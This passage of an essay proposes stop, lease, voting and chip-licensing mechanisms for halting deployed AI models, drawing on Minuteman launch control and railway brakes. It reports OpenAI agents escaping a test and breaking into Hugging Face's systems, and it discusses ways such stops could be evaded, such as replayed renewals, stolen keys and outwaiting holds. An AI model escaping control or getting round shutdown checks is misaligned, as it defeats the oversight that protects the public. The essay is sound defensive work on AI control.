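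Each additional route to the missiles also gives an intruder another way in. Blair, the former launch officer, argued in Time that during the 2010 outage someone might have hacked into the radio receivers that the silos keep for the aircraft. The intruder would still have needed valid codes, but a backup crew needs codes too, so they can leak from more places. Blair recalled that in 1993 unauthorised people aboard an EC-135, the E-6B's predecessor, had access to the book of unlock codes because its custodian had mishandled it.

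Railways treat silence in the opposite way, and a lost signal stops the train. They learned this partly from George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, which worked only when the driver sent compressed air down the train, so a burst hose left carriages without brakes. A few years later Westinghouse reversed the design so that air pressure in the pipe held the brakes off. Any loss of pressure then applied them, whether the driver had opened a valve or a hose had burst. Railway signals work the same way. A small current through the rails holds the signal at clear, and a broken rail or a power failure turns it red.

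In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) uses the railway as the model of a "networked" stop, one that has to work across a connected system, and notes that Congress required continuous brakes on interstate trains in 1893. Westinghouse's two brakes correspond well to two ways of stopping an AI model. A stop order is like the brake of 1869, because it works only if the signal gets through. A lease, which is an expiring permission to run a model, is like the later brake, because the model stops if no renewal arrives.

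An AI company can combine the Minuteman rule with the railway rule. When one command centre drops out, others should be able to issue stop orders in its place, just as any crew in a squadron can take over from another. A site that has lost contact with every command centre should stop.

Stopping can be harmful, however. A driver whose train is on fire in a tunnel should usually try to drive out of the tunnel before braking. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez complains that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. A half-finished answer does little damage, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them disordered.

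### How a lease works

A command centre renews each site's lease at regular intervals, and equipment at the site stops the model if no renewal arrives in time. Programmers have used leases since the 1980s to manage shared files. The leases expire so that a computer that crashes while it has exclusive use of a file can't lock everyone else out indefinitely.

Suppose a lease lasts 15 minutes and the command centre renews it every five minutes, resetting the remaining time to 15 minutes. Each site then has ten minutes left just before a renewal arrives. If the command centre stops sending renewals, every site stops between 10 and 15 minutes later, even if no further message can reach it.

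The sites react to an accidental loss of contact in the same way. A site keeps running through any break shorter than ten minutes, provided it keeps requesting a renewal and gets one as soon as contact returns. Any break longer than 15 minutes stops it. If all fifty sites lost contact with every command centre for 45 minutes, the length of the F.E. Warren outage, they would all stop within the first 15 minutes and stay idle for at least another 30. An operator that promises 99.9 per cent availability can have only about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. This one fault would use up 30 to 35 of those minutes, not counting a staged restart that might take hours.

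More generally, if a lease lasts *T* minutes and the command centre renews it every *r* minutes, withholding renewal stops a site after between *T* − *r* and *T* minutes. The site is certain to keep running only through breaks shorter than *T* − *r*. With renewals every five minutes, a site would need a lease of at least 50 minutes to keep running through a 45-minute break, but a site that nobody could reach might then also run for 50 minutes. No choice of numbers avoids this trade-off, because the site receives no renewal whether the command centre has deliberately refused it or a cable has been cut.

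While the links work, a stop order can take effect within seconds, so the lease matters only if the order can't get through. A one-hour lease might therefore be acceptable for a model that only answers questions, though probably not for one whose agents can break into other computers. A site could also shut down in stages. For example, it might refuse new agent tasks after 15 minutes without contact, throttle the model after 30 and stop it after 60. A short fault would then hardly affect most users, and the riskiest work would end first.

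If a lease gave only an expiry time, such as 10:15, anyone who set the site's clock back an hour would gain an extra hour of running time. A safer method is for the site to include a fresh random number in each request and for the command centre to sign a reply containing that number. The site then counts 15 minutes from when it sent the request, using a timer that nobody can turn back. An attacker can't reuse an old renewal because it has the wrong number, and a delayed reply leaves the site with less time. The timer and the switch it operates should be separate from the machines that run the model.

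The company must also decide how many command centres have to agree to each renewal. The table is for a hypothetical company with five centres, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being out of action when a renewal is due.

| Renewals a site needs | Chance that too few centres are working | Centres that must withhold renewal to stop a site |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.001 per cent | Five |
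| Three of five | 0.9 per cent | Three |
| All five | 41 per cent | One |

Minuteman needs only one centre to answer the six-hour prompt, which is sensible when the aim is to keep the missiles under normal control. If an AI site needed only one renewal, a single faulty or hostile centre could keep a model running after the other four had decided to let its lease lapse. Requiring all five renewals would cause constant outages. Three is a reasonable compromise, although common-cause failures would make outages more likely than estimated in the table. Whichever number is chosen, an explicit stop order should take effect immediately and make the site ignore later renewals.

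### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI's rule is to pause an agent when an alarm can't be resolved, somewhat as a railway stops trains when a signal is lost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring behind this rule. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model has done and whatever reasoning is available. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

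Whoever wants the agent to continue must therefore justify it, but the pause still depends on people. OpenAI describes no mechanism for pausing the agent if nobody answers the page, so it could keep running if the team is absent, whereas a lease would expire without anyone acting. Axios reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would not depend on someone answering the page.

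OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the alert and the investigation each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour after the activity was detected.

A one-hour limit might have been short enough in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, according to Axios. An agent that could do damage in ten minutes would require a much shorter limit, or an automatic pause while people investigated.

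The monitoring applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to evaluations in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. Astra had not yet been released, so the rule mainly affected OpenAI's own research. A company might be more reluctant to pause a public model at fifty sites on an unresolved alarm, because that could interrupt millions of people rather than inconvenience some researchers.

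### When command centres disagree

If several centres can command the same site, two of them may send it contradictory orders. This is hardest to avoid during a network split, when a fault divides the centres and sites into groups that can't communicate with each other.

Suppose a company stopped a model at all fifty sites yesterday with order 107, and its staff now believe the alarm was false. At 10:00 a fault splits the network. Command centres A and B can reach twenty sites, and C, D and E can reach the other thirty. At 10:05 the staff at A find new evidence of danger and issue another stop order, number 108. At 10:10 the staff at C, D and E, unaware of this, agree to lift yesterday's stop. C sends the order, also numbered 108 because that is the next number on its side of the split. Their thirty sites restart. At 10:30 engineers repair the network, and both orders reach every site.

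Order numbers alone can't settle this conflict. Adding the centre's letter would distinguish order 108-A from order 108-C, but sites still wouldn't know which to follow. Following the later order would be dangerous, because all fifty sites would then run the model on the authority of people who had never seen A's evidence.

A better rule is that stop orders take priority. A site may run the model only if no stop order is in force, and a resume order cancels only the stops it lists by number. Order 108-C lists stop 107, so it has no effect on 108-A. When the network recovers, the thirty running sites stop again and the other twenty stay stopped, whichever order arrived first. If everyone then agrees that 108-A was a mistake, they can issue a new resume order that lists it.

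Any one centre should be able to stop the model, since during a split it may be the only one that can reach a particular site. Lifting a stop should require three of the five centres. Two separated groups could then never both lift a stop, because that would require six centres.

These rules settle the conflict only after the network recovers. From 10:10 to 10:30, thirty sites ran a model that A had ordered them to stop. Leases would not have prevented this, because C, D and E were enough to renew them. The company could shorten that period only by adding another route across the split, such as a satellite link between the centres.

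The rule that stop prevails would also let a single centre keep the model down by issuing one stop after another, either through a software fault or because someone had stolen its signing key. If three of the other centres agree, they should be able to cancel that centre's key, so that sites reject its new orders, and then lift the stops it has already issued.

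## Two votes to launch, one order to hold

Any system with several command centres needs rules for how many must agree to act and how many can prevent action. In a Minuteman squadron, two centres acting together can launch. One centre can order a hold, but the others can override it. An AI company could use the same voting system, but it would have to almost reverse the numbers.

### From key turn to launch

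A launch order would reach the crew as a coded message. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the two officers at Delta One, the retired centre, would then have checked that the message was genuine, unlocked a small red safe and taken a key each. They would have strapped themselves into their chairs, read the codes aloud to each other letter by letter, and turned their keys at the end of a countdown.

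On more recent consoles, the crew enables the missiles with a separate command and sets their war plan before turning the keys. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from the missile wing at F.E. Warren, explains that the officers have to turn a key and three other switches at the same time. This takes four hands, so one officer could not do it alone.

The key turn sends a launch vote along the buried cable. A crew can address its vote to any number of the squadron's missiles, according to a photo caption in the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The missiles don't launch yet. Equipment at each silo records which centre voted, and in the original design it ignored further votes from that centre. When a vote arrives from a second centre, an automatic sequence checks the missile, opens the silo door and ignites the first stage in less than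 a minute.

An immediate launch takes two votes. "One crew can't launch by themselves," a code controller at the base told Wiese. But if an attack destroyed four of a squadron's five centres, a strict two-vote rule would leave the last crew unable to fire the squadron's fifty missiles. Minuteman therefore has a single-vote backup, and aircraft can also supply a second vote. In the original design, a lone vote took effect after six hours. Blair wrote in Time that missiles wait about half an hour for crews to cancel an illicit command, which may be the same kind of timer with a shorter delay.

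A timer like this would be very dangerous if nobody could interrupt it. Any one centre can interrupt it by sending an inhibit, which holds back a launch that another centre has ordered.

### The hold that left missiles cocked

The best account of how the inhibit first worked is the U.S. Air Force's once-secret, three-volume *Fletcher Committee* report (1961). Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had written to the Air Force that April about Minuteman's lack of flexibility. As designed, it could launch missiles only in blocks of fifty, each with a single target. By July he was also asking about safety, and the Air Force set up a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive who later ran NASA. Its members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Rand, Harvard, Caltech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's research agency and the CIA. They had nine weeks to report, and the first missile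 was due to be ready in less than a year.

The designers intended the inhibit to counter a launch vote that a crew sent through error, confusion or disloyalty. They also saw that an enemy agent in one control centre could use a strong inhibit to keep fifty missiles in their silos. They therefore made it weak on purpose, so that a launch vote from a second centre started the countdown whether or not anyone had sent an inhibit.

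| Orders reaching a silo in the 1961 design | Result |
|---|---|
| One launch vote | Launch after six hours |
| Votes from two centres | Countdown begins |
| One vote, then an inhibit | The missile holds, but the vote still counts |
| One vote, an inhibit, then a vote from another centre | Countdown begins |

The committee found the danger in the third case. The inhibit stopped the timer on the first vote without erasing the vote, so a squadron that normally needed two votes to launch now needed only one more. The squadron stayed in that condition, which the engineers called "cocked", until someone had taken action at each silo, and crews at some of the centres might not have known about it.

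This protection would also have been lost when it was most needed. A launch vote followed by an inhibit means something has already gone badly wrong, and the committee expected the other crews to be waiting for a launch order and "quite trigger happy". One of them might respond to any message that sounded urgent. A deranged officer, whom the second vote normally kept from doing harm, could now "act effectively".

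The committee wanted the silos to return to normal automatically after a short delay, and a light in each control centre to show when missiles were cocked. The delay was essential because if an inhibit erased votes at once, one officer could block a genuine launch for ever by sending inhibits continually. A delay of a few minutes would prevent this, since crews who receive the same genuine order vote at nearly the same time, and the second vote would arrive before the first expired.

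A rival design, from Boeing and a Rand engineer named Bower, omitted the inhibit. Instead, every launch vote would expire after perhaps five minutes. This would have prevented a lone surviving centre from ever launching, so the designers let it send a coded request for every other centre to report. If none replied, the silos would accept a single vote.

To see how much an expiry time helps, suppose that the crews in a squadron together send one mistaken launch vote every ten years on average, and that these mistakes are independent. If a vote expires after five minutes, the chance that a second mistake follows in time is about one in a million. If the first vote stays in force for a week while teams drive to fifty silos, the chance is about one in 500. The real difference might be smaller, because a crew that had just watched another centre try to launch would not be acting independently.

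The inhibit command seems to have stayed weak. More than half a century later, Wiese writes that several centres can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

### One vote to stop

Requiring two votes to launch a missile makes sense because launching is the dangerous act. When someone has reason to stop an AI model, the danger is in letting it continue or bringing it back. One centre should therefore be able to stop the model, and at least two should have to agree to restart it.

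Suppose a company has five command centres, each independently out of action 10 per cent of the time. If one vote is enough to order a stop, the stop fails only when all five are out, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The same calculation applies to a silo that five centres can reach.

If a stop takes two votes, it also fails when exactly one centre is working. There are five ways for that to happen, so the total is:

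0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00046

The two-vote stop fails about once in 2,200 attempts, and the one-vote stop once in 100,000.

A two-vote rule is better at preventing mistaken stops. Suppose each centre has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly ordering a stop in a given month. With a one-vote rule, the chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.005. With a two-vote rule, two centres have to make the mistake in the same month. Five centres form ten pairs, so the chance is about 10 × 0.001², or 0.00001.

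On these assumptions, the one-vote rule would cause a false stop about once in 17 years, and the two-vote rule once in more than 8,000 years. Once in 17 years seems acceptable, given that OpenAI and Google each had an hours-long outage for ordinary reasons between December 2024 and June 2025. But the result depends heavily on a guess about how often people make mistakes. If each centre had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error every day instead of every month, the one-vote rule would cause a false stop almost twice a year.

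### Failures that centres share

The assumption of independence is even weaker. Minuteman's engineers knew this and included a warning about it in one of their main methods of analysis, the fault tree. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event, such as an accidental launch, and traces it back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced the method in a 1962 study of Minuteman launch control, and Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* (1963) applied it to a later version of the system.

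When an accident requires two failures, a fault tree analyst multiplies their probabilities. Boeing warned that the result is always too small if the same fault can cause both failures. Suppose two centres are each out of action 10 per cent of the time, and half of this comes from a power supply they share. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 gives a 1 per cent chance of losing both. But the power supply alone takes out both centres 5 per cent of the time, so the true figure is a little over 5 per cent. The plan adds that a shared fault can matter even when it looks negligible beside the other faults.

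Five centres suffer far more from this than two. Suppose that only 5 per cent of each centre's failures come from a cause that disables all five together, and the rest are independent. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, and the independent failures add almost nothing:

0.005 + 0.095⁵ ≈ 0.005

A one-vote stop now fails once in 200 attempts instead of once in 100,000. The table applies the same 5 per cent share to mistaken stops, which could also have a common cause, such as a false alarm on every centre's screens.

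| Rule | Stop fails, independent centres | Stop fails, 5 per cent shared | False stop in a month, independent centres | False stop in a month, 5 per cent shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 0.00001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| Two votes | 0.00046 | 0.0054 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 |

More centres would hardly help, because even with ten the chance of losing all of them at once would still be about 0.005. Halving the share of failures that are common to all the centres would halve that chance. A company with five centres should therefore spend its money on making them different from one another before it builds a sixth. It could buy their software from different suppliers, never update two centres on the same day, and connect them through different networks. The five centres at F.E. Warren shared one cable network, so a single loose circuit card could cut off all fifty missiles in 2010.

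Votes can also share a weakness. The U.S. Air Force committee found that one person doing maintenance at a silo could learn the launch codes from its decoder. With enough time, that person could forge votes from two centres and fire the whole squadron. The rule required only two valid codes, which everyone had assumed would come from two crews. An AI company would make the same mistake if it kept all five centres' signing keys in one computer system, where a single thief could copy them.

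The table also weakens part of the case for one-vote stops. Once the centres share even a few failures, a two-vote stop is almost as dependable as a one-vote stop (0.0054 against 0.0050) and causes far fewer mistaken stops. If broken equipment were the only concern, a company should probably require two votes.

Three other considerations favour one vote. During a network split, only one centre may be able to reach a particular site. Getting a second centre to agree takes time, which matters if an agent is breaking into computers. And the crews may disagree about whether to stop at all. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous, and each crew has a 70 per cent chance of deciding to stop the model. If they judge independently, the chance that all five let it continue is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. Under a two-vote rule, the model also continues if only one crew is convinced, which raises the total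 to about 3 per cent. People's judgement varies much more than the condition of well-kept machines, so the choice of rule makes the most difference when crews might disagree.

### People in similar conditions

Crews are unlikely to judge independently. The U.S. Air Force committee warned that the usual assumption of independence "is not appropriate when considering the actions of people in similar environments". It admitted that nobody had systematic data, and noted only that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers "occur in spurts". It was also sceptical of the tiny accident probabilities that Minuteman's designers had calculated, because the chance that the analysts had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher. The same objection applies to the 0.00001 in the table.

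Minuteman crews have a lot in common. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, writes that a typical launch officer practises hundreds of mock launches in training, and that hours in the simulator had conditioned him to expect a launch order to lead inexorably to full-scale nuclear war. All five centres in his squadron were also vulnerable to the same Soviet attack. People with the same training, doing the same dull job, may cut the same corners. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *leaving the door open to more scrutiny* reports that a crew at Minot in April and another at Malmstrom that May deliberately left the blast door open while one officer slept, against the rules. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the bases are hundreds of miles apart and the crews presumably hadn't coordinated.

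In an AI command centre, the most likely shared failure is probably disbelief. If the last twenty alarms were false, every crew may dismiss the twenty-first. If all five crews always decided alike, and each had a 70 per cent chance of acting, they would be no better than one crew, and the model would keep running 30 per cent of the time under any voting rule. The committee had a similar worry about the silo guards, whose intrusion alarms often went off for no reason. It also thought launch duty might wear officers down, since "the well done job is doing nothing", and suggested giving them something more constructive to do as well, such as college courses.

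An AI company could give its crews other work and recruit them from different backgrounds. Security specialists might staff two centres, engineers who run the service another two, and people from outside the company the fifth. Every crew should see the raw evidence as well as the monitoring system's summary, because a mistake in the summary would mislead them all.

Voting also guards only against misuse by the voters, so it can't catch a false order sent to all of them. One night in October 1973, an emergency message told Blair and his crewmate in Montana to prepare their missiles for launch. He later learned that a few senior officials had raised the worldwide alert while President Nixon slept. Blair points out that launch officers had no way to know whether the president had really approved an order, because the military held the codes that made it valid. Every crew that received a well-made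 false order would have judged it authentic, so a second vote would have added no protection. Similarly, if two AI centres restart a model because the same executive phoned them both, the company has in effect counted one vote twice. Each centre should judge the evidence for itself.

### Holds that a second centre confirms

A one-vote stop lets anyone who can deceive, bribe or threaten the staff of one centre take the model away from all its users. A company with five centres gives an attacker five places to try, and a competitor or an extortionist might find the attempt worthwhile. The more hospitals, banks and governments depend on the model, the more harm a false stop would do, and the more attractive it would be as sabotage.

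The U.S. Air Force committee took the same kind of threat seriously, noting that nobody knew how readily people might collude. The usual two-person rule might be good enough in most cases, but fifty Minuteman missiles could launch at once, so the committee suggested requiring more than two people. It also recommended a simple wall between the two officers in a control centre, so that neither could see the other during a launch and it would be harder for one to force the other to turn a key.

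An AI company could make a single centre's order temporary. Any centre could impose a hold, which would pause the model at every site for thirty minutes. The replicas would stay in memory with their work saved, so the service could resume in minutes without the slow, staged restart that follows a full stop. The other centres would immediately see the hold and the reasons for it. If any of them agreed, the hold would become a full stop with no time limit. Otherwise, it would end after the thirty minutes.

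This removes most of the incentive for sabotage. Someone who threatened the staff of one centre could pause the model for only thirty minutes, and would need to control a second centre to pause it for longer. A centre whose hold is not confirmed should have to wait a day before ordering another, or it could keep the model paused indefinitely. At worst, a hostile centre could then cause half an hour of downtime a day until three of the others cancelled its key. Preventing a hold would be much harder, because an attacker would need to stop all five centres from ordering one.

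However, the time limit could let an intruder restart the model by waiting. If the intruder cuts off four centres and the fifth orders a hold, nobody can confirm it, and the model starts again after thirty minutes. A site should therefore end a hold only if people at two other centres have signed messages saying they have seen it and don't support it. Without those messages, the model should stay paused. The roll call in the Boeing and Bower design similarly gave a lone centre more power once it was clear that the others were gone.

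The drawback is that a crew that is right but can't convince any of its colleagues can hold the model for only half an hour. That is acceptable for a model that answers homework questions, but if the model can find and exploit software flaws on its own, the company might prefer to hold it until three centres have voted to let it continue, even though this makes sabotage easier.

### Restarting

The number of centres needed for a restart can depend on how many support the stop. Only one centre supports an unconfirmed hold, so two others should be able to outvote it and end the hold, just as two Minuteman crews can override an inhibit. Two centres support a confirmed stop, so lifting it should take three. Requiring three of the five centres also prevents two halves of a split network from both lifting a stop.

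Requiring three votes to restart has little downside. With the same independent 10 per cent outages, too few centres would be working 0.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent if two votes were enough. The model would then stay down longer than necessary, which is inconvenient but usually safe. If each centre has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly voting to restart, and these errors are independent, the chance that three do so together is about one in a hundred million, compared with one in 100,000 for two. Common causes would raise both figures considerably.

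The flaw the Fletcher Committee found could easily reappear here. Suppose a model is under a confirmed stop, and on Monday centres C and D vote to restart it. No third centre agrees, so the model stays stopped. On Thursday new evidence shows the model is more dangerous than anyone had thought. If Monday's votes still count, one mistaken vote from E would restart it at every site, and the staff at E might not know that theirs was the deciding vote.

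Restart votes should therefore expire, perhaps after an hour, which gives three centres enough time to confer and vote. Any new hold or stop order should cancel all existing restart votes, so that the centres have to vote again with the new evidence. Every centre should also display how many restart votes are in force and when they expire, like the warning light the committee wanted for cocked missiles. Each site must clear expired and cancelled votes automatically. Under the 1961 design, someone would have had to visit fifty silos to clear a single stray vote, and an AI company's staff could take just as long to clear one by hand from fifty data centres in several countries.

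## Keeping a site disabled until it is enabled

Voting rules can't help if an electrical fault or a saboteur produces the same signals as two genuine votes. The U.S. Air Force committee that found the flaw in the inhibit command therefore recommended a second safeguard, a Launch Enable System that would be independent of the network carrying launch votes and would keep every missile disabled until a crew deliberately enabled it. An AI company could similarly keep its serving sites disabled until it enabled them, either by using chips that need a renewable licence or by encrypting a model's weights and controlling who gets the key.

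### A switch between the order and the igniter

The committee's engineers did not trust the launch codes alone. The last check on a launch command was a mechanical decoder that compared it with an 18-bit code. The engineers estimated that a random electrical signal, perhaps from a failing power supply, would probably trigger a launch after about 15 hours. A longer code would have made this less likely, but a switch that disconnected the igniter would prevent a launch whatever signals arrived.

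Early crews had cruder ways to prevent an accidental launch. According to a 1962 crew manual quoted in Blair (2015), one more fault after a particular alarm could start a countdown. The crew was to make the missile recalibrate its guidance system, blocking a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, could only send a security team to park a truck on the silo lid. If the lid blew open, the truck might fall in and crush the missile.

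Each silo was already due to have a suitable switch, the Safety Exchange Device, which kept the missile from firing while maintenance crews were inside. The committee first considered having an officer control this switch from a room beside each silo, built as strong as the silo. The officer would receive launch orders directly from headquarters, check them with the control centre, and watch the site by closed-circuit television. Until the officer acted, neither the igniter nor the silo door motor would have power.

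The Air Force office developing the missile had three objections. Staffing 600 silos around the clock would double the cost of operating each missile over five years. The officers would be hard to protect from a nuclear attack. And people who trusted the new switch might relax other precautions, though the committee thought procedures and training could prevent this.

The committee then considered moving the officer farther away. One officer next to a control centre could enable ten missiles through the existing cable trenches, and a wing commander could enable 150.

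| Who enables the missiles | Posts needed for 600 missiles | Missiles one post can enable |
|---|---|---|
| Officer beside each silo | 600 | 1 |
| Officer beside each control centre | 60 | 10 |
| Wing commander | 4 | 150 |

The committee said that each step in moving control away from the silo made sabotage easier. Someone could tamper with a longer cable in more places, and one false order could enable more missiles. There would also be nobody at the silo to notice an intruder, and the committee found "no real solution" to that problem.

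An AI company can afford more staffed posts than the Air Force could. Keeping someone on duty at a post at all times takes about five people, so fifty serving sites would need about 250. That expense is modest compared with the cost of fifty buildings full of AI chips, and many of those buildings already have technicians on duty. The company could therefore require approval from both a person at the site and a distant command centre before a stopped model runs there again.

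The committee settled on a compromise. Each control centre would have ten enable switches, one for each silo in its flight. The crew would have to set a four-letter word on four dials to reach the switches, and the wing commander or a higher headquarters could withhold that word until it was needed. At the silo, a motor would turn the Safety Exchange Device. The system would also keep a disabled silo from registering launch votes.

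The committee acknowledged the weaknesses: the switches were in the same room as the launch keys, a long cable connected them to the silo, and a motor did what an officer would otherwise have done by hand. But the Air Force could have the main parts ready for the first missiles, and adding the rest later would be "exceptionally easy".

The same switches could interrupt some launches already under way. A squadron could fire its fifty missiles in a salvo, all at once, or in a "ripple", with delays of up to half an hour set in advance at the silos. A salvo would be over too quickly to stop. In a ripple, crews could turn their switches back to safe and hold any missile whose delay had not run out. The committee thought this might be useful if headquarters had sent the wrong war plan, or if the first missile or two had launched by accident.

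### Armed by a cut cable

The designers also had to decide what a silo should do if the cable from its enable switch broke. They had the control centre send each silo a steady tone while the switch was at "safe". Turning the switch to "arm" stopped the tone, which armed the missile, so a cut cable would arm it too.

Minuteman's designers called this system "fail-enabled" and chose it over a fail-safe design. With a fail-safe design, losing contact would have kept the missiles disabled, so one explosion that cut the cables around a control centre would have put all ten of its missiles out of use.

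The choice let a saboteur remove the safeguard just by digging up a cable. The missile would lose its extra protection, although a launch would still require valid votes. The crew might not know, because a silo whose direct line had failed would arm without any signal reaching the control centre. Even when the line worked, a report that a missile was armed would look the same as a report that someone had lifted the telephone at the silo.

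Other crews could not take over these switches, because each centre could enable or disable only its own flight. If an attack destroyed four of the five centres, their forty missiles would arm automatically, and the surviving crew could not hold some of them back while launching others.

An AI site should use the opposite rule and stay disabled unless it holds a current authorization, as with a lease. The committee rejected that rule because it feared that a broken cable would disable missiles, and operators who fear outages may be tempted to reject it too.

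### The eight zeros

A lock of this kind also depends on the people who hold the combination. By the 1970s, crews enabled their missiles from a panel with eight wheels for setting a code. Blair says that until 1977 the code was 00000000, that every crew knew it, and that the launch checklist included making sure the wheels were at zero.

The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Under the manual in force in 1973, crews were to keep the wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". Those words alone don't prove his claim, because a launch isn't a normal condition. But the launch checklist had no step for entering another code, and the crew only turned a switch beside the wheels.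 The 1978 manual's checklist has that step, because by then the code came with the launch order.

His best evidence is the Strategic Air Command's declassified history of 1977, according to which the command had to take the enable code out of the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". So before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to enable the missiles, whatever the digits were. The lock could stop an outsider who didn't know the code, but not a crew acting without orders.

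According to Nextgov, Blair wrote in a 2004 essay that the Air Force chose the zeros because it worried more about delaying a launch than about an accidental one. The documents he quotes do not give this motive, but it is plausible. For much the same reason, the designers in 1961 had made missiles arm when a cable broke.

The Air Force introduced real codes when they helped it save money. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts for those who remained, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. It then needed a lock that the other officer couldn't open alone. The missile's developers had worried in 1961 that a better lock would lead people to relax other precautions, but the command decided to relax a precaution first and added the lock to compensate.

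### Chips that need a licence

Several researchers have proposed AI chips that would stop working unless someone renewed their licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. This is usually called "offline licensing" because the chip doesn't need an internet connection, and its owner can deliver the licence as a small file.

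In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. A regulator signs a licence that specifies one chip, a number of clock cycles and the licence's own serial number. When the chip starts, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's identity, and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has already accepted. It then permanently records the serial number, adds the cycles to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts until it has a new licence.

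Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a busy chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. Refusing to renew such a licence is too slow for an emergency, but it would eventually stop chips that no stop order could reach, including stolen ones.

Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but could soon fill the memory that records them. Petrie estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare permanent bits. If a chip had 100 and each licence used one, weekly licences would use them up in nearly two years, and daily licences in a little over three months. A chip could avoid the problem by putting a fresh random number in each request, as a site can when it renews a lease.

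An owner with a good laboratory might also tamper with the firmware version's meter or the circuit that halts the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of small locks, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops performing its operation when the allowance reaches zero.

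A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits, whereas finding one weakness is usually enough. The blocks check signatures with a public key, so they hold no secret worth stealing.

Neither design distinguishes between models, so refusing a licence to a site that runs three models on the same chips stops all three. Petrie expects owners to automate their requests, and the authority may automate its approvals too. If nobody looks at the requests or is prepared to refuse one, the licence protects no better than an unlock code set to all zeros.

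### Tracking exists, licensing mostly doesn't

Nobody appears to sell an AI chip that works this way yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware controls of this general type its lowest readiness rating, reserved for ideas without a working prototype. The Center for a New American Security takes a more favourable view, according to Axios. It says that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into every advanced chip.

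Companies and lawmakers have concentrated on locating chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The software lets them prove each chip's identity and location to American export officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will answer to its chief executive and board. But tracking a chip doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Nvidia stressed that the tracking service it introduced in December 2025 had no kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

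The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is also about location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year to require exported chips to have some means of detecting smuggling, which could be as simple as periodic inspections.

The chip industry's trade association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster recalled representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Licensing is harder than tracking, because the chip has to withstand an owner who wants to keep using it. But the episode is a reason to be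 sceptical if the industry calls licensing infeasible too. Tracking would also provide a reliable way to identify each chip, which licensing needs.

Petrie designed the security blocks to resist a secret project with a billion dollars and the chips in its possession. A company that wants to stop its own model has an easier task, because the more likely opponents at its serving sites are an intruder on the network or the model itself, and neither can take a chip apart. Simpler equipment in the building may therefore be enough. Barnett and colleagues give their highest readiness rating to controls at the data centre level, including kill switches for chips.

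### Weights that need a key

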